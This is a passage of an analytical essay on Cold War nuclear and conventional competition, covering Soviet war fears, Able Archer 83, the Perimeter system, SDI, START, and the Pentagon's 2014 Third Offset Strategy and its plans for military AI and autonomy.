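The interviewees also described leaders who were terrified of nuclear war. In 1972 the General Staff briefed Leonid Brezhnev on an imaginary American first strike that killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85% of the country's industry. It then asked him to press a button to launch a practice retaliation with dummy warheads. Danilevich recalled that Brezhnev turned pale, trembled, and repeatedly asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. Danilevich said the political leadership did not take part in another nuclear exercise before his own career ended in 1990.

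When Hines asked about reports of a war scare in the early 1980s, Danilevich said he vividly remembered the tension, especially in 1983, but that there had never been a war scare in the General Staff. He said nobody there had believed an American nuclear strike was a real likelihood. He thought the KGB might have exaggerated the danger because it didn't understand military affairs.

His answer is compatible with the fear of a first strike, because a general can believe that a rival is building forces for one, and might use them in a severe crisis, without expecting an attack soon. But the interviewees also had reasons to slant their answers. The American threat justified decades of Soviet missile building, and denying any panic made the General Staff look more competent than the KGB.

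Their memories weren't always reliable either. Vitalii Kataev, a party official who dealt with the missile industry, listed the American MX missile as a threat from the mid-1960s. When Hines objected that the programme had begun in the 1970s, Kataev insisted that Soviet intelligence had reported the name much earlier.

Marshall was not entirely satisfied with the study and noted that Hines had left BDM before finishing it. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, infer that Marshall doubted the study's claim that arms manufacturers, more than the armed forces, determined how many missiles the Soviet Union built. That doubt doesn't much affect the evidence about fear. Burr and Savranskaya also suggest questions for further research, including how Soviet officials thought Americans saw Soviet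 forces and how those officials expected a war in Europe to begin.

### A longer conventional war

American accuracy worried the interviewees for nuclear as well as conventional reasons. Kataev said that by the early 1980s, in Soviet estimates, better accuracy and other improvements had tripled the effective power of the American nuclear arsenal. Western analysts often measured a warhead's power against a hardened target as

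Y^(2/3) / CEP²,

where Y is its explosive yield. By this measure, reducing the typical miss distance by 42% triples a warhead's power without making the explosion any larger. Soviet strategists concluded from such jumps that parity could not last, and that they would be safe only if they were clearly ahead. American strategists could draw the same conclusion, so accuracy was bad for arms-race stability.

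The officers disagreed about how to respond to conventional precision weapons. General Makhmut Gareev, a former deputy chief of the General Staff, recalled that Ogarkov wanted to buy similar weapons by spending less on infantry, civil defence and aircraft carriers. Critics replied that Soviet industry couldn't compete. Gareev preferred cheap countermeasures, such as operational manoeuvre groups.

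Danilevich also described how long the General Staff had expected a war in Europe to stay conventional:

| Date | Expected length of the conventional phase |
| --- | --- |
| Early 1970s | Hours or days |
| 1977 | 5 or 6 days |
| 1979 | Possibly the whole first operation, as far as France |
| 1980–81 | Possibly the whole war |

A main reason he gave was that NATO's own exercises had begun to include much longer periods without nuclear weapons. Soviet officers also expected the SS-20 to deter NATO from using nuclear weapons first. One general implied that it had made some officers more eager for war, as the stability-instability paradox would predict.

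A longer conventional phase gave leaders more time to stop a war before anyone used nuclear weapons, but it also gave NATO more time to damage Soviet nuclear forces by accident. In the submarine example, a 5-day war would leave 15 of the 20 missile submarines, while a 30-day war would leave only 4.

### RYAN and Able Archer

RYAN, named after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack", was a KGB project to detect preparations for a surprise attack. In February 1983 the KGB sent some of its posts abroad a list of signs to watch for. The project's indicators came to include unusually full government car parks, changes at blood banks, museums evacuating their collections and the mass slaughter of livestock.

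The final list, which was not ready until 1986, had 292 indicators. If each one had an independent 1% chance of appearing on an ordinary day, at least one would appear on 95% of days. The list was therefore of little use without a good way to weigh the indicators, and in late 1983 Soviet-bloc intelligence services were still arguing about how to do that. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that officers abroad had to report alarming information even if they didn't believe it.

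From 7 to 11 November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons. In that year's scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany with chemical weapons, and NATO escalated to an all-out nuclear attack. Gordievsky later said that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent its posts an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases, and that the KGB feared a real countdown might have begun.

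An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. Leonard Perroots, who had run intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, disagreed. He had noticed Soviet forces going on alert during the exercise and advised against raising American readiness in response. When he retired in 1989, he complained that nobody had taken the danger seriously enough, and the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel, investigated.

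In a February 1990 report, which the government released in 2015, the board said that the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It argued that RYAN had increased the leaders' fears, leading to demands for more reports, which frightened them further. But it admitted that it was hard to tell how worried Soviet commanders had been about the exercise itself.

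Miles argues that nobody in the Soviet leadership feared an attack. He found that RYAN was still mostly a research project on using computers in intelligence. A month before Able Archer, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the Stasi that the central decisions about RYAN had yet to be made. East German and Czechoslovak military reports treated the exercise as routine. The Stasi had a spy at NATO headquarters, and Soviet officers listened to NATO's nuclear communications and believed they would recognise a real order. The Politburo, the party's top committee, held an emergency meeting in September after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, but at its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic matters.

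The Politburo's silence on 15 November is weaker evidence than it looks, because the exercise had ended four days earlier and nothing had happened. Andropov was also too ill to attend and may have followed events from his sickbed, although his bodyguards remembered no emergency visits. The East European records show the views of Moscow's allies, which may have differed from those of Soviet leaders. Miles has a better argument, which is that the alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons and anyone who feared a disguised attack should have been most worried.

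Miles wrote before February 2021, when the State Department published further papers on the alert. They reported that Soviet commanders had ordered crews to load nuclear bombs onto some aircraft in East Germany. This makes the alert look more serious than a show of readiness, but it doesn't reveal why the commanders gave the order or whether political leaders knew about it. Soviet records could settle most of the dispute:

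| Record | Would point to a war scare | Would support Miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders for the air force alert | They describe the exercise as possible cover for an attack | They match the orders for earlier NATO exercises |
| The KGB telegram of 8 or 9 November | Moscow sent it as a warning and also told the leaders | It was a routine request, or it never existed |
| Andropov's daily briefings | They discuss a possible attack | They barely mention the exercise |

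The evidence so far suggests that some Soviet commanders took serious precautions, but that Soviet leaders did not think an attack was coming. No document or witness from the leadership shows that it considered striking first. The Soviet alert could still have become dangerous if American commanders had responded with an alert of their own, which Perroots advised against.

### Launch on warning

The Soviet Union was preparing for a surprise American attack long before 1983. In the 1960s its crews needed five or six hours to fuel a missile and another two or three to attach the warhead. Planners thought they could do little after an American attack, so they meant to strike first if they saw one coming. By the mid-1970s some missiles could be launched within about a minute of an order, and the Soviet Union could launch on warning, firing after it detected enemy missiles but before they landed.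 Danilevich said that by 1980 Moscow had renounced striking first, though Hines thinks the military never entirely gave up the option.

Launching on warning was mostly an improvement on planning to strike first. A country that plans to strike first has to guess what its enemy is about to do, while one that launches on warning waits until it detects incoming missiles. If the system works, an attacker also gains little by aiming at silos, because they will be empty when its missiles arrive. But warning systems can raise false alarms. If a system produces one serious false alarm a year, and leaders in calm times would believe one in a thousand, the chance of a mistaken launch over 20 calm years is about 2%. If leaders in a crisis would believe one in ten, a single false alarm then carries a 10% chance of a mistaken launch, five times the risk of those 20 years combined.

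On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite system wrongly reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his decision. Miles takes this as further evidence that Soviet officers did not expect an attack. But Petrov later explained that the system had shown only five missiles and that he doubted anyone would start a nuclear war with so few. A false alarm showing hundreds might have been harder to dismiss.

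### Perimeter

The Soviet Union also looked for a way to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders or cut their communications. Its engineers put radio transmitters on missiles in heavily protected silos. Once in flight, these command missiles would broadcast launch orders to the nuclear missiles below. The system became known as Perimeter, or the Dead Hand.

The interviewees contradicted each other about whether Perimeter could work without a person. Kataev described a version that leaders would unlock in a crisis. Sensors would then launch the command missiles if they detected the light, shock, radiation or air pressure of nuclear explosions. He and General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said the automatic trigger had entered service. Viktor Surikov, who said he had helped design it, told Hines that Akhromeyev had rejected it on Korobushin's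 own advice. Danilevich also said work had stopped because the trigger was too dangerous. Hines concluded that the command missiles were very probably in service by the late 1970s, but that the automatic trigger might never have been. According to later accounts, Perimeter entered service in 1985, and a small crew in a deep bunker would make the final decision.

Perimeter could have made a mistaken launch less likely. Leaders who trusted it did not have to decide within five minutes whether an alarm was real, because they could wait to see whether a warhead exploded and still be sure of retaliation. The danger was in a conventional war, when leaders might have unlocked the system and NATO bombs might have cut off the bunker from Moscow. The crew would then have had to judge from its instruments whether the war had become nuclear.

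Moscow also kept Perimeter secret, so while the system could reassure the few Soviet leaders who knew about it, it could not discourage an American president from thinking that a strike on the Kremlin might prevent retaliation.

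## Did the competition pay, and did it end the Cold War?

In December 1987 Gorbachev signed a treaty with the United States eliminating the SS-20 and the Pershing II, the missiles that had caused many of the alarms of 1983. He let the communist governments of eastern Europe fall in 1989, and the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991.

One popular explanation is that the United States won by making the contest too expensive. On this account, Reagan's military build-up, and above all his Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), forced Moscow to choose between ruinous spending and giving in. If so, Soviet defence spending should have risen sharply after about 1980, or Soviet leaders should at least have believed that it soon would.

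### How much did the Soviet Union spend?

Estimates of the share of Soviet output that went to defence vary enormously.

| Estimate | Share of Soviet output |
| --- | --- |
| Official defence budget, 1980s | about 2–3% |
| Gorbachev's revised figure for 1989 | about 8–9% |
| CIA, before 1976 | 6–8% |
| CIA, after a revision in 1976 | 11–13% |
| CIA, mid-1980s | 15–17% |
| Andrew Marshall and some outside economists | over 20%, sometimes over 30% |

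The official Soviet defence budget left out most weapons purchases and research. The CIA raised its estimate in 1976 mainly because its analysts learned that Soviet arms factories were less efficient than they had thought, so the same tanks and missiles had cost far more roubles. The highest estimates also include costs such as subsidies to allies and factories kept ready for wartime production, and are often based on a smaller figure for the size of the economy. If the CIA put defence at 15% of output, but the economy was a quarter smaller than it thought, the same spending would be 20% of output.

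In a 2000–01 article on the end of the Cold War, the political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth put Soviet military spending at 15 to 20% of GDP. The United States spent about 6% at the height of Reagan's build-up. The Soviet burden was very heavy, but it had been heavy for a long time. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein pointed out in *The Atlantic* in 1994 that the CIA's estimates showed no jump in Soviet spending in response to Reagan. Spending may have grown somewhat faster for a couple of years after 1985, but by 1989 Gorbachev was cutting it.

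The burden is also a poor explanation for the fall in Soviet growth from about 4% a year to 2%. If the government had cut defence from 15% of output to 6% and invested the difference, and each extra rouble of investment had raised annual output by 5 to 10 kopecks, growth would have been 0.45 to 0.9 percentage points faster. That is less than half of the lost growth. The armed forces also took the best engineers and materials, which this estimate leaves out, so the burden probably slowed growth by more than this. Even so, American competition seems to have made it harder for Moscow to spend less, without forcing it to spend much more.

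### Slow growth, cheap oil and Gorbachev

Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the Soviet Union had been falling behind since the 1970s, was supporting expensive allies, and was cut off from the international production networks that were making Western companies more efficient. They thought retreat was the most likely response to these problems, even without a jump in spending, and many conservative officials accepted that some change was necessary. On this view technology mattered a great deal, but the civilian lead in computers and manufacturing mattered at least as much as any American weapon.

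Robert English, a historian of Soviet reform, replied in 2002 that economic decline doesn't explain which policies leaders chose in response. Gorbachev's two predecessors had seen much the same economic figures and made no comparable concessions. Gorbachev and his advisers had absorbed years of unorthodox thinking about security and wanted to join the West as much as to save money. Brooks and Wohlforth answered that these ideas had become persuasive because of the decline. One case can't easily settle the disagreement, but a more hardline leader in 1985 could plausibly have cut consumption and held on for another decade or two, since North Korea has carried a very heavy military burden for much longer than that.

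The price of oil roughly halved in 1986, which made the Soviet Union's problems worse because oil was its main source of the foreign currency that paid for imported grain and machinery. But Gorbachev had begun seeking agreements with Washington in 1985, so the fall in price can't have started this change in policy. It better explains why he ran short of money and needed Western loans a few years later.

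In a 2002 article on the collapse of the command economy, the economic historian Mark Harrison argued that the Soviet economy was growing slowly in the early 1980s but wasn't falling apart. It depended on managers and workers expecting punishment if they ignored the plan, and when that expectation disappeared in the late 1980s, output fell. If Harrison is right, the collapse followed more from Gorbachev's reforms and the weakening of the state than from the arms race. The Cold War was also largely over before the collapse, since the Soviet Union had given up control of eastern Europe in 1989. Whatever led Moscow to stop competing therefore doesn't necessarily explain why the country broke up.

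### How a poor shield could help a first strike

On 23 March 1983 Reagan called for research into destroying Soviet missiles before they reached the United States. SDI, which the Pentagon set up the following year, had no settled design. Its planners imagined several layers of defence. Satellites with lasers or small interceptors would attack missiles while their engines were still burning, other weapons would attack the warheads as they coasted through space, and ground-based interceptors would attack any warheads that remained.

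A perfect shield would have ended mutual assured destruction. Many strategists were more worried about an imperfect one, because it would work best for a country that had struck first. Suppose the Soviet Union has 6,000 missile warheads and the United States has 1,000 interceptors, each of which stops one warhead. If the Soviet Union attacks first, 5,000 warheads arrive. If the United States attacks first and destroys 85% of the Soviet warheads, only 900 are left to retaliate, and the interceptors can stop them all.

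Soviet leaders immediately accused Reagan of planning this. American intelligence analysts applied the same reasoning to Soviet missile defences that year. They thought those defences would do little against a full American attack but could be valuable against a weakened retaliation.

### Lasers, then cheaper answers

For a long time, writing on SDI relied almost entirely on American sources, as Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative* notes. *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (Podvig, 2017) uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, the party official who misremembered the history of the MX missile when Hines interviewed him. The papers are more reliable than his memory because they include copies of official documents and notes he took at the time.

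A Soviet commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototype laser or particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The defence industry wanted to build them anyway. On 15 July 1985 the government approved two large research programmes, D-20 for ground-based missile defences and SK-1000 for space weapons. The programmes were supposed to have the technology ready by 1995, but the government did not commit to deploying it. Many of the projects had begun before SDI, and SK-1000 included nearly every Soviet launcher and satellite project, including the Mir space station. Podvig suspects that the industry was using SDI to protect its funding.

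The most ambitious project was Skif, a satellite that would attack other satellites with a laser. Engineers had been working on it since 1976 but had no suitable laser, so they prepared a mock-up with some targeting equipment. By early 1987 Gorbachev was trying to limit weapons in space, and officials cancelled every experiment that might look like a weapons test. The Politburo approved the launch at the last moment. The rocket worked at the launch on 15 May, but a software error kept the mock-up from reaching orbit. By September all work on the next spacecraft had stopped.

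Soviet engineers had meanwhile concentrated on getting missiles past a defence. In October 1986 the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures, and the following July the military and industry presented detailed plans. Missiles would have shorter-burning engines, bodies that rotated so that a laser couldn't keep heating one spot, and better decoys. One study proposed giving each SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, eight small second stages, so that one target would become eight early in its flight. Weapons from a parallel programme would attack the American satellites directly.

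The shorter burn shows why such measures could be cheap. An interceptor that flies at speed v for t seconds can reach a circle of area π(vt)². If the Soviet Union halved its missiles' burn time, each American satellite would cover only a quarter of the area, and the United States would need about four times as many. Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, had said in 1985 that a defence was worth building only if adding to it cost less than overcoming it. SDI was unlikely to pass that test, and it might have imposed higher costs on the United States than on the Soviet Union.

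The United States spent roughly $30 billion on SDI in its first decade. Podvig describes most of the Soviet countermeasures as relatively inexpensive and within reach of existing technology. The Soviet Union didn't deploy the missile countermeasures because they were meant for a defence that the United States never built.

### From Reykjavik to the missile treaty

SDI had more effect on negotiations than on the Soviet budget. When Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev offered to halve both countries' long-range nuclear forces, including the SS-18, and to remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe. The two leaders appeared to agree in principle to eliminate all nuclear weapons. In return, Gorbachev wanted both countries to stay for ten years in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences, and to confine research on space-based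 defences to the laboratory. Reagan refused the laboratory limit, and they left without an agreement.

SDI's supporters see the size of the Soviet offers as proof of how frightened Moscow was. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, always felt that the program had played some part in the end of the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Soviet leaders were certainly concerned, and officials who knew how far Soviet computers lagged had reason to think that American research might produce something unexpected.

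Podvig thinks SDI mostly hindered arms control. When talks resumed in 1985, the Soviet Union didn't soften its position on missiles to try to get limits on SDI, as it probably would have if limiting SDI had been its main goal. At Reykjavik the dispute over SDI prevented an agreement on deep cuts. In December 1987 Gorbachev signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles without getting any new limits on SDI.

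Podvig attributes the change to the countermeasures, which he says had given Soviet leaders the confidence to go ahead. This can't be the full explanation, because Gorbachev had stopped linking the treaty to SDI in February 1987, five months before the plans were finished. He may have already trusted the scientists who said SDI wouldn't work, or decided that he needed an agreement more than a limit on research. Either explanation is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of SDI drove him to the treaty, since he kept making concessions as that fear declined.

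### Did a nuclear lead buy anything?

Even if the competition didn't bankrupt the Soviet Union, it could have been worthwhile for other reasons. Jervis, Waltz and the political scientist Charles Glaser argued that competing in nuclear weapons, at least, couldn't be worthwhile once each side was certain to be able to retaliate. They expected the side that cared more about the stakes to do better in a crisis, regardless of how many warheads each side had.

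In Mahnken's *Book Review Roundtable*, Brendan Green summarises why he thinks American leaders had good reasons to doubt this. In a place like Berlin, both sides could believe they were defending the existing order, so it wasn't obvious who would care more. New technology might also undo the stalemate. And a government that wrongly thought it could win a nuclear war might take risks that a better-informed rival would avoid, which gave each side a reason to influence the other's beliefs. Green argues that the United States could therefore benefit in peacetime without escaping the stalemate, by reassuring allies, discouraging Soviet challenges and drawing Soviet money into less threatening weapons.

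In *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11*, by Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), the historian Marc Trachtenberg reports that a former senior intelligence official told Green that in the 1970s the United States could have sunk every Soviet missile submarine at sea on a signal. The claim is anonymous and nobody tried such an operation, but it fits other evidence that Soviet submarines were easy to track.

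In the same roundtable, Glaser concedes that Soviet submarines were more vulnerable than he and his colleagues had known, and that their theory may need qualifying. But he notes that Soviet silos were hard to destroy in the years when the submarines were most vulnerable, so the Soviet Union could still have devastated the United States. He doubts that reducing the damage from a nuclear war would have given an American president much bargaining power, since the remaining damage would still have far exceeded anything at stake. He also finds that the officials in Green's documents wanted weapons that could hit Soviet missiles but seldom asked how many Soviet warheads would survive.

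Fiona Cunningham, another reviewer, makes the related objection that the leaders who bought these weapons never clearly explained how a better arsenal would make Moscow back down in a crisis if Moscow could still destroy several American cities. Without that explanation, it is hard to call their policy a rational pursuit of advantage, even if they thought it was one.

Jasen Castillo is persuaded by much of Green's book but sees a danger in partial success. Nobody gains by striking first unless it reduces the damage they suffer. If it can turn total destruction into something a country might survive, each side has some reason to strike before the other does. So a competition that partly escaped mutual assured destruction could have hurt crisis stability while providing only a small advantage.

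The reviewers also disagree with Green about who wanted the competition. Green found that civilian leaders often asked for more ambitious nuclear options than the armed services did, which undermines the idea that generals and arms manufacturers forced the race on them. Scott Sagan replies that the services still controlled the details. In the 1980s, civilian officials discovered that military planners had defined "city" in a way that meant Soviet cities would have been destroyed even under an order to spare them. Green accepts this but sees it as the military resisting a more competitive policy. In his view, the generals preferred one enormous attack, while civilians wanted to be able to fight a limited nuclear war.

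Green says that the United States came close to escaping the nuclear stalemate but never did, and that policymakers judged the peacetime benefits worth the cost. He explains well why they competed, but whether they judged correctly depends partly on what the Soviet Union was doing, which they had badly misread.

### The window of vulnerability

In the late 1970s, many American officials and commentators believed that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90% of American silo-based missiles in a surprise attack. They called the coming years a "window of vulnerability", which became a leading argument for building the MX missile. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) compares the American estimates with figures in Kataev's papers.

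| | American estimate | Soviet figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical miss of improved missiles, about 1980 | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |
| Pressure that Soviet silos could withstand | 5,000 pounds per square inch, or even more | 1,500 at most, and 150 or less for 41% of silos |
| Soviet silo missiles that would survive an American first strike | about 650 | about 300 |

A warhead's power against a silo falls with the square of its typical miss distance, so an estimate of 250 metres for a missile that typically missed by 400 overstated that power by about two and a half times. Podvig calculates that the Soviet Union barely reached in 1991 the capability that American intelligence had credited it with in about 1981.

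Podvig also argues that the Soviet build-up was mainly intended to make retaliation possible. The Soviet Union spent heavily on stronger silos, mobile missiles and early warning, and decided against deploying guided warheads that would have been much more accurate. It bought three new types of multiple-warhead missile at once largely to satisfy the rival design bureaus. Deciding against the guided warheads would have been an odd choice for a country planning to strike first. The spending on silos and mobile missiles is weaker evidence of Soviet intentions, since such a country would also want its remaining missiles to survive.

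These findings help Green explain why the Soviet Union was worried, but they weaken the case for the American build-up. The United States was paying to close a gap that didn't exist, and its new weapons made a real Soviet problem worse. The findings also support Marshall's view that bureaucratic habits drove much of Soviet procurement, which means American pressure influenced it less than supporters of the exhaustion theory assume.

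### What the United States won in START

The strongest evidence that the United States benefited from its technological lead is the treaty that came out of the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START). The talks began in 1982, and the treaty, agreed in July 1991, cut long-range nuclear forces. In *Negotiating Primacy*, Cameron (2025) argues that Washington used the language of stability to get a treaty that favoured the United States.

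The Reagan administration described large silo-based missiles with many warheads as the most destabilising weapons. It had a good argument, because such missiles are both useful for a first strike and tempting to attack. The argument also suited the United States, which by American estimates had 24% of its long-range warheads on land-based missiles in 1980, compared with 75% for the Soviet Union. The administration said much less about its own planned Trident II submarine missile, which would be accurate enough to destroy silos. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Reagan privately, "We want to affect their force structure."

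| Issue | Soviet position in 1985 | Treaty of 1991 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile defence | New limits needed before offensive cuts | No new limits |
| Heavy silo missiles | No special cuts | Cut from 308 to 154 |
| Long-range cruise missiles on aircraft | Ban | Allowed, with generous counting rules |
| Long-range cruise missiles at sea | Ban | High limits on nuclear ones, outside the main treaty and without verification |
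| Mobile land-based missiles | Allow | Allowed, with restrictions |

The treaty's counting rules let both sides deploy more than the nominal limit of 6,000 warheads. An American B-52 bomber could carry 20 cruise missiles but counted as carrying 10. This rule covered up to 150 bombers, so 3,000 missiles counted as only 1,500 warheads. A Soviet analysis expected the United States to deploy more than 8,300 warheads under the treaty and the Soviet Union about 7,400. Halving the heavy missiles still improved crisis stability, whatever Washington's motives. Cameron objects that the treaty left the United States almost free to improve its comparable weapons.

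Gorbachev knew how uneven the bargain was, and told the American secretary of state that the United States had given him "just sunflower seeds". His reasons for accepting it changed. At first he hoped large concessions would bring large ones in return. By 1988 he was saying that his economic reforms couldn't succeed without a significant cut in military spending, and in 1991 he wanted Western financial aid. Some of his diplomats also thought the Soviet Union relied too much on vulnerable silos and would be safer with a different force.

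He also thought that small nuclear advantages were meaningless as long as any attacker would suffer unacceptable retaliation, a view very close to Jervis's and Waltz's. START is therefore awkward evidence for both sides of the theoretical dispute. The American lead in submarines, bombers and cruise missiles brought favourable terms, as Green would expect. But the Soviet leader who accepted those terms didn't think they mattered much, and one who shared Green's view of the nuclear balance would probably have refused them.

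## What did the Third Offset Strategy of 2014 try to repeat?

The American lead in precision weapons outlasted the Soviet Union. For about two decades after the Gulf War, the United States could send ships, aircraft and troops almost anywhere and expect to have nearly all the guided weapons in any fight. China and Russia studied that war and bought guided weapons of their own. By 2014 Chinese missiles could threaten American aircraft hundreds of miles from China's coast, and the ships and bases those aircraft needed. Pentagon planners called this anti-access/area denial (A2/AD), which means using long-range weapons to keep an opponent's forces out of a region or make it too dangerous for them to operate there.

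In War on the Rocks' *Offset Strategies & Warfighting Regimes*, Shawn Brimley, a former White House official, reduced the problem to how the United States could defeat an enemy that had "guided munitions parity".

On 15 November 2014 Chuck Hagel, Obama's defence secretary, announced a Defense Innovation Initiative, which he expected to grow into a third offset strategy. It was a response to China and Russia, which he said had been "heavily investing in military modernization programs to blunt our military's technological edge" while American forces were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan.

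### A history chosen for a purpose

Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, ran the initiative. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, a RAND study by Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021), reports that he got the idea of a third offset from a talk posted on YouTube that January. The speaker, Paul Kaminski, had worked on stealth under William Perry. He presented the nuclear build-up of the 1950s and the precision weapons of the 1970s as two uses of the same strategy. Work met Kaminski, Perry and Andrew Marshall, and named a new study of his own after the 1973 study of long-range weapons.

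Work also took practical lessons from the 1970s. His aide Greg Grant recalled that Work thought such a change had to come from the top and concentrate on particular military problems. Work also noticed that Perry had started small and improved the technology until the services accepted it, rather than ordering the Air Force to drop everything for guided weapons.

Work made large claims for the earlier offsets. He told Manea (2018), in *The Role of Offset Strategies in Restoring Conventional Deterrence*, that precision weapons had convinced Soviet generals an invasion would probably fail, and had helped "in no small way" to end the Cold War. The evidence that the generals were alarmed is good, but there is much less evidence that their alarm ended the Cold War. Gentile and colleagues point out that nobody can know whether either offset would have stopped a Soviet attack, since none came. Stephanie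 O'Sullivan, a senior intelligence official who helped lead the initiative, told them that the "myth" of the earlier offsets had been useful for inspiring people.

### Work's five elements

A year after Hagel's speech, Work explained his main idea at the same conference. The Department of Defense's official transcript, *Reagan Defense Forum*, records five elements of that idea.

Learning systems would respond to attacks that come too fast for people to handle. Work's examples included cyber attacks, jamming and missiles flying at six times the speed of sound. Such a missile covers about 2 kilometres a second, so a ship that detected it 100 kilometres away would have about 50 seconds to respond.

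Human-machine collaboration meant using computers to help people make better decisions. Robert Work cited a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters and supercomputers. The example is weaker now because chess programs have become so strong that a human partner adds little. His military example was the F-35 fighter, which combines data from many sensors and displays the result inside the pilot's helmet.

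He used "assisted human operations" to mean giving individual soldiers wearable electronics and access to the whole network. He told Manea that the inspiration was a drawing a special forces soldier had made on a whiteboard in the early 2000s. It showed satellites, aircraft, intercepted signals and informants sending information directly to one man about to carry out a raid.

Human-machine combat teaming would put crewed and uncrewed machines in the same fight. For example, Navy SEALs wanted to protect the first person to enter a building, so engineers from MIT built them a small drone that could fly into a room, map it with a laser and find the people inside. A second drone would first blow the door open.

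The last element was networked autonomous weapons, which would resist jamming and hacking. They would coordinate with one another during an attack and adjust to the enemy's defences.

Work said that linking all five would produce "the reconnaissance strike complex of the 21st Century", borrowing the Soviet term. The network would still find and hit targets, but software would handle much more of the process in between.

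### Why autonomy, and who decides?

If both sides can hit whatever they find, the side that understands the battle and acts sooner has the advantage. Robert Work expected artificial intelligence (AI) to provide that speed. A Defense Science Board study on autonomy had persuaded him. By his account, every member believed that AI and autonomy were at a turning point, but said they couldn't prove it.

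He intended to keep people "in the loop", approving each attack, or "on the loop", watching the system and able to stop it. Machines would decide alone only in some cases, such as cyber defence, electronic warfare and missile defence. He wanted many programs, each built for one task, rather than a general machine commander.

This restriction conflicts with the argument for speed. Suppose a network takes five minutes to find a target and prepare an attack, and an officer takes 30 seconds to approve it. If AI cuts the five minutes to 10 seconds, the whole process falls from 330 seconds to 40, which is most of the possible gain, and a person still decides. But a rival that removes the officer needs only 10 seconds. Work saw this difficulty. He thought Russia and China might be more willing to let machines choose whom to kill, and said only "I'm afraid we will see" about which kind of network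 would win.

Speed was also supposed to make defence affordable. Guided missiles favour the attacker, because a single missile that gets through can destroy its target. Defenders have usually fired expensive interceptors at cheaper missiles. Suppose each attacking missile costs $1 million and the defender fires two $2 million interceptors at it. The defender then spends four times as much as the attacker. If guns could stop the missile with five $100,000 guided shells, the defender would spend half as much as the attacker. Work called this idea Raid Breaker, after Assault Breaker, and it depended on sensors and computers fast enough to aim the guns.

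Work accepted nuclear parity, but thought conventional parity made war more likely. He wanted American conventional forces to be clearly superior, so that neither China nor Russia would risk a fight. Brimley supported the strategy, but warned that when both sides have precision weapons, each may feel it must fire them before they are destroyed. Clear American superiority could give China even more reason to fire early. There is a nuclear danger too, because China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. An American attack on conventional missiles might destroy part of China's nuclear force.

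### Small offices and small sums

Recently created offices did much of the practical work. Ashton Carter, who succeeded Hagel in 2015, had set up the Strategic Capabilities Office in 2012 to find new uses for weapons the Pentagon already had. The office adapted the SM-6, an anti-aircraft missile, to attack ships. It also worked on using old B-52 bombers to carry large loads of missiles for newer aircraft. Its budget grew from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016.

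Carter also set up the Defense Innovation Unit, originally called the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, in Silicon Valley. The CIA already had a venture capital firm there, In-Q-Tel, which took shares in the companies it supported. The Pentagon's unit took no shares and aimed to sign contracts within about 60 days. After a slow start, Carter replaced its director in May 2016. The new director, Raj Shah, took on a project only if some part of the armed forces would help pay for it. The SEALs' drones led to a $1.5 million contract. Shah thought the drones mattered less than showing the Pentagon that it could buy things quickly.

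Robert Work started Project Maven in April 2017. American drones over Iraq and Syria were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and Maven used machine learning to search the footage for people, vehicles and other objects. Google helped build it. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter objecting to the company's part in "the business of war", and Google decided not to renew its contract. The project continued with other companies.

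The Pentagon's budget request of February 2016 planned a modest sum for the Third Offset, about $18 billion over five years, including $3.6 billion in the first. The first-year sum was about 0.6% of that year's defence request, and would have been about 5% of the research request even if all of it had gone to research. Malcolm Currie's battlefield weapons had made up almost 40% of the research request in 1976, though his figure covered more kinds of weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hagel Unveils Defense Innovation Initiative* reports that Hagel expected the initiative's effect on the budget to grow as it matured. Work said in 2015 that he would have moved faster with more money.

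The armed services were another obstacle, because they feared that new technology would come at the expense of their existing brigades, squadrons and ships. Work created a panel of senior officials to press the services to adopt the technology, supported by a group of the officials' deputies called the Breakfast Club.

### Why the name disappeared

Mattis, who became defence secretary in January 2017, agreed with much of the Third Offset but saw it as a way to get new capabilities rather than as a strategy. Work left that July. His successor, Patrick Shanahan, chaired the senior panel only once, and it last met in mid-2018. The Congressional Research Service had already published *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?* in December 2017.

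Gentile and colleagues argue that the name "Third Offset" fell out of use largely because Work's view had prevailed. In 2014 the White House had avoided calling China a competitor. The National Defense Strategy of 2018 made competition between states the Pentagon's main concern, ahead of terrorism, and gave AI and autonomy a prominent place. The Defense Innovation Unit became permanent that August. Gentile and colleagues thought it was too early to say whether the Third Offset would ever offset Chinese or Russian weapons, but judged that it had changed American strategy and improved cooperation with Silicon Valley.

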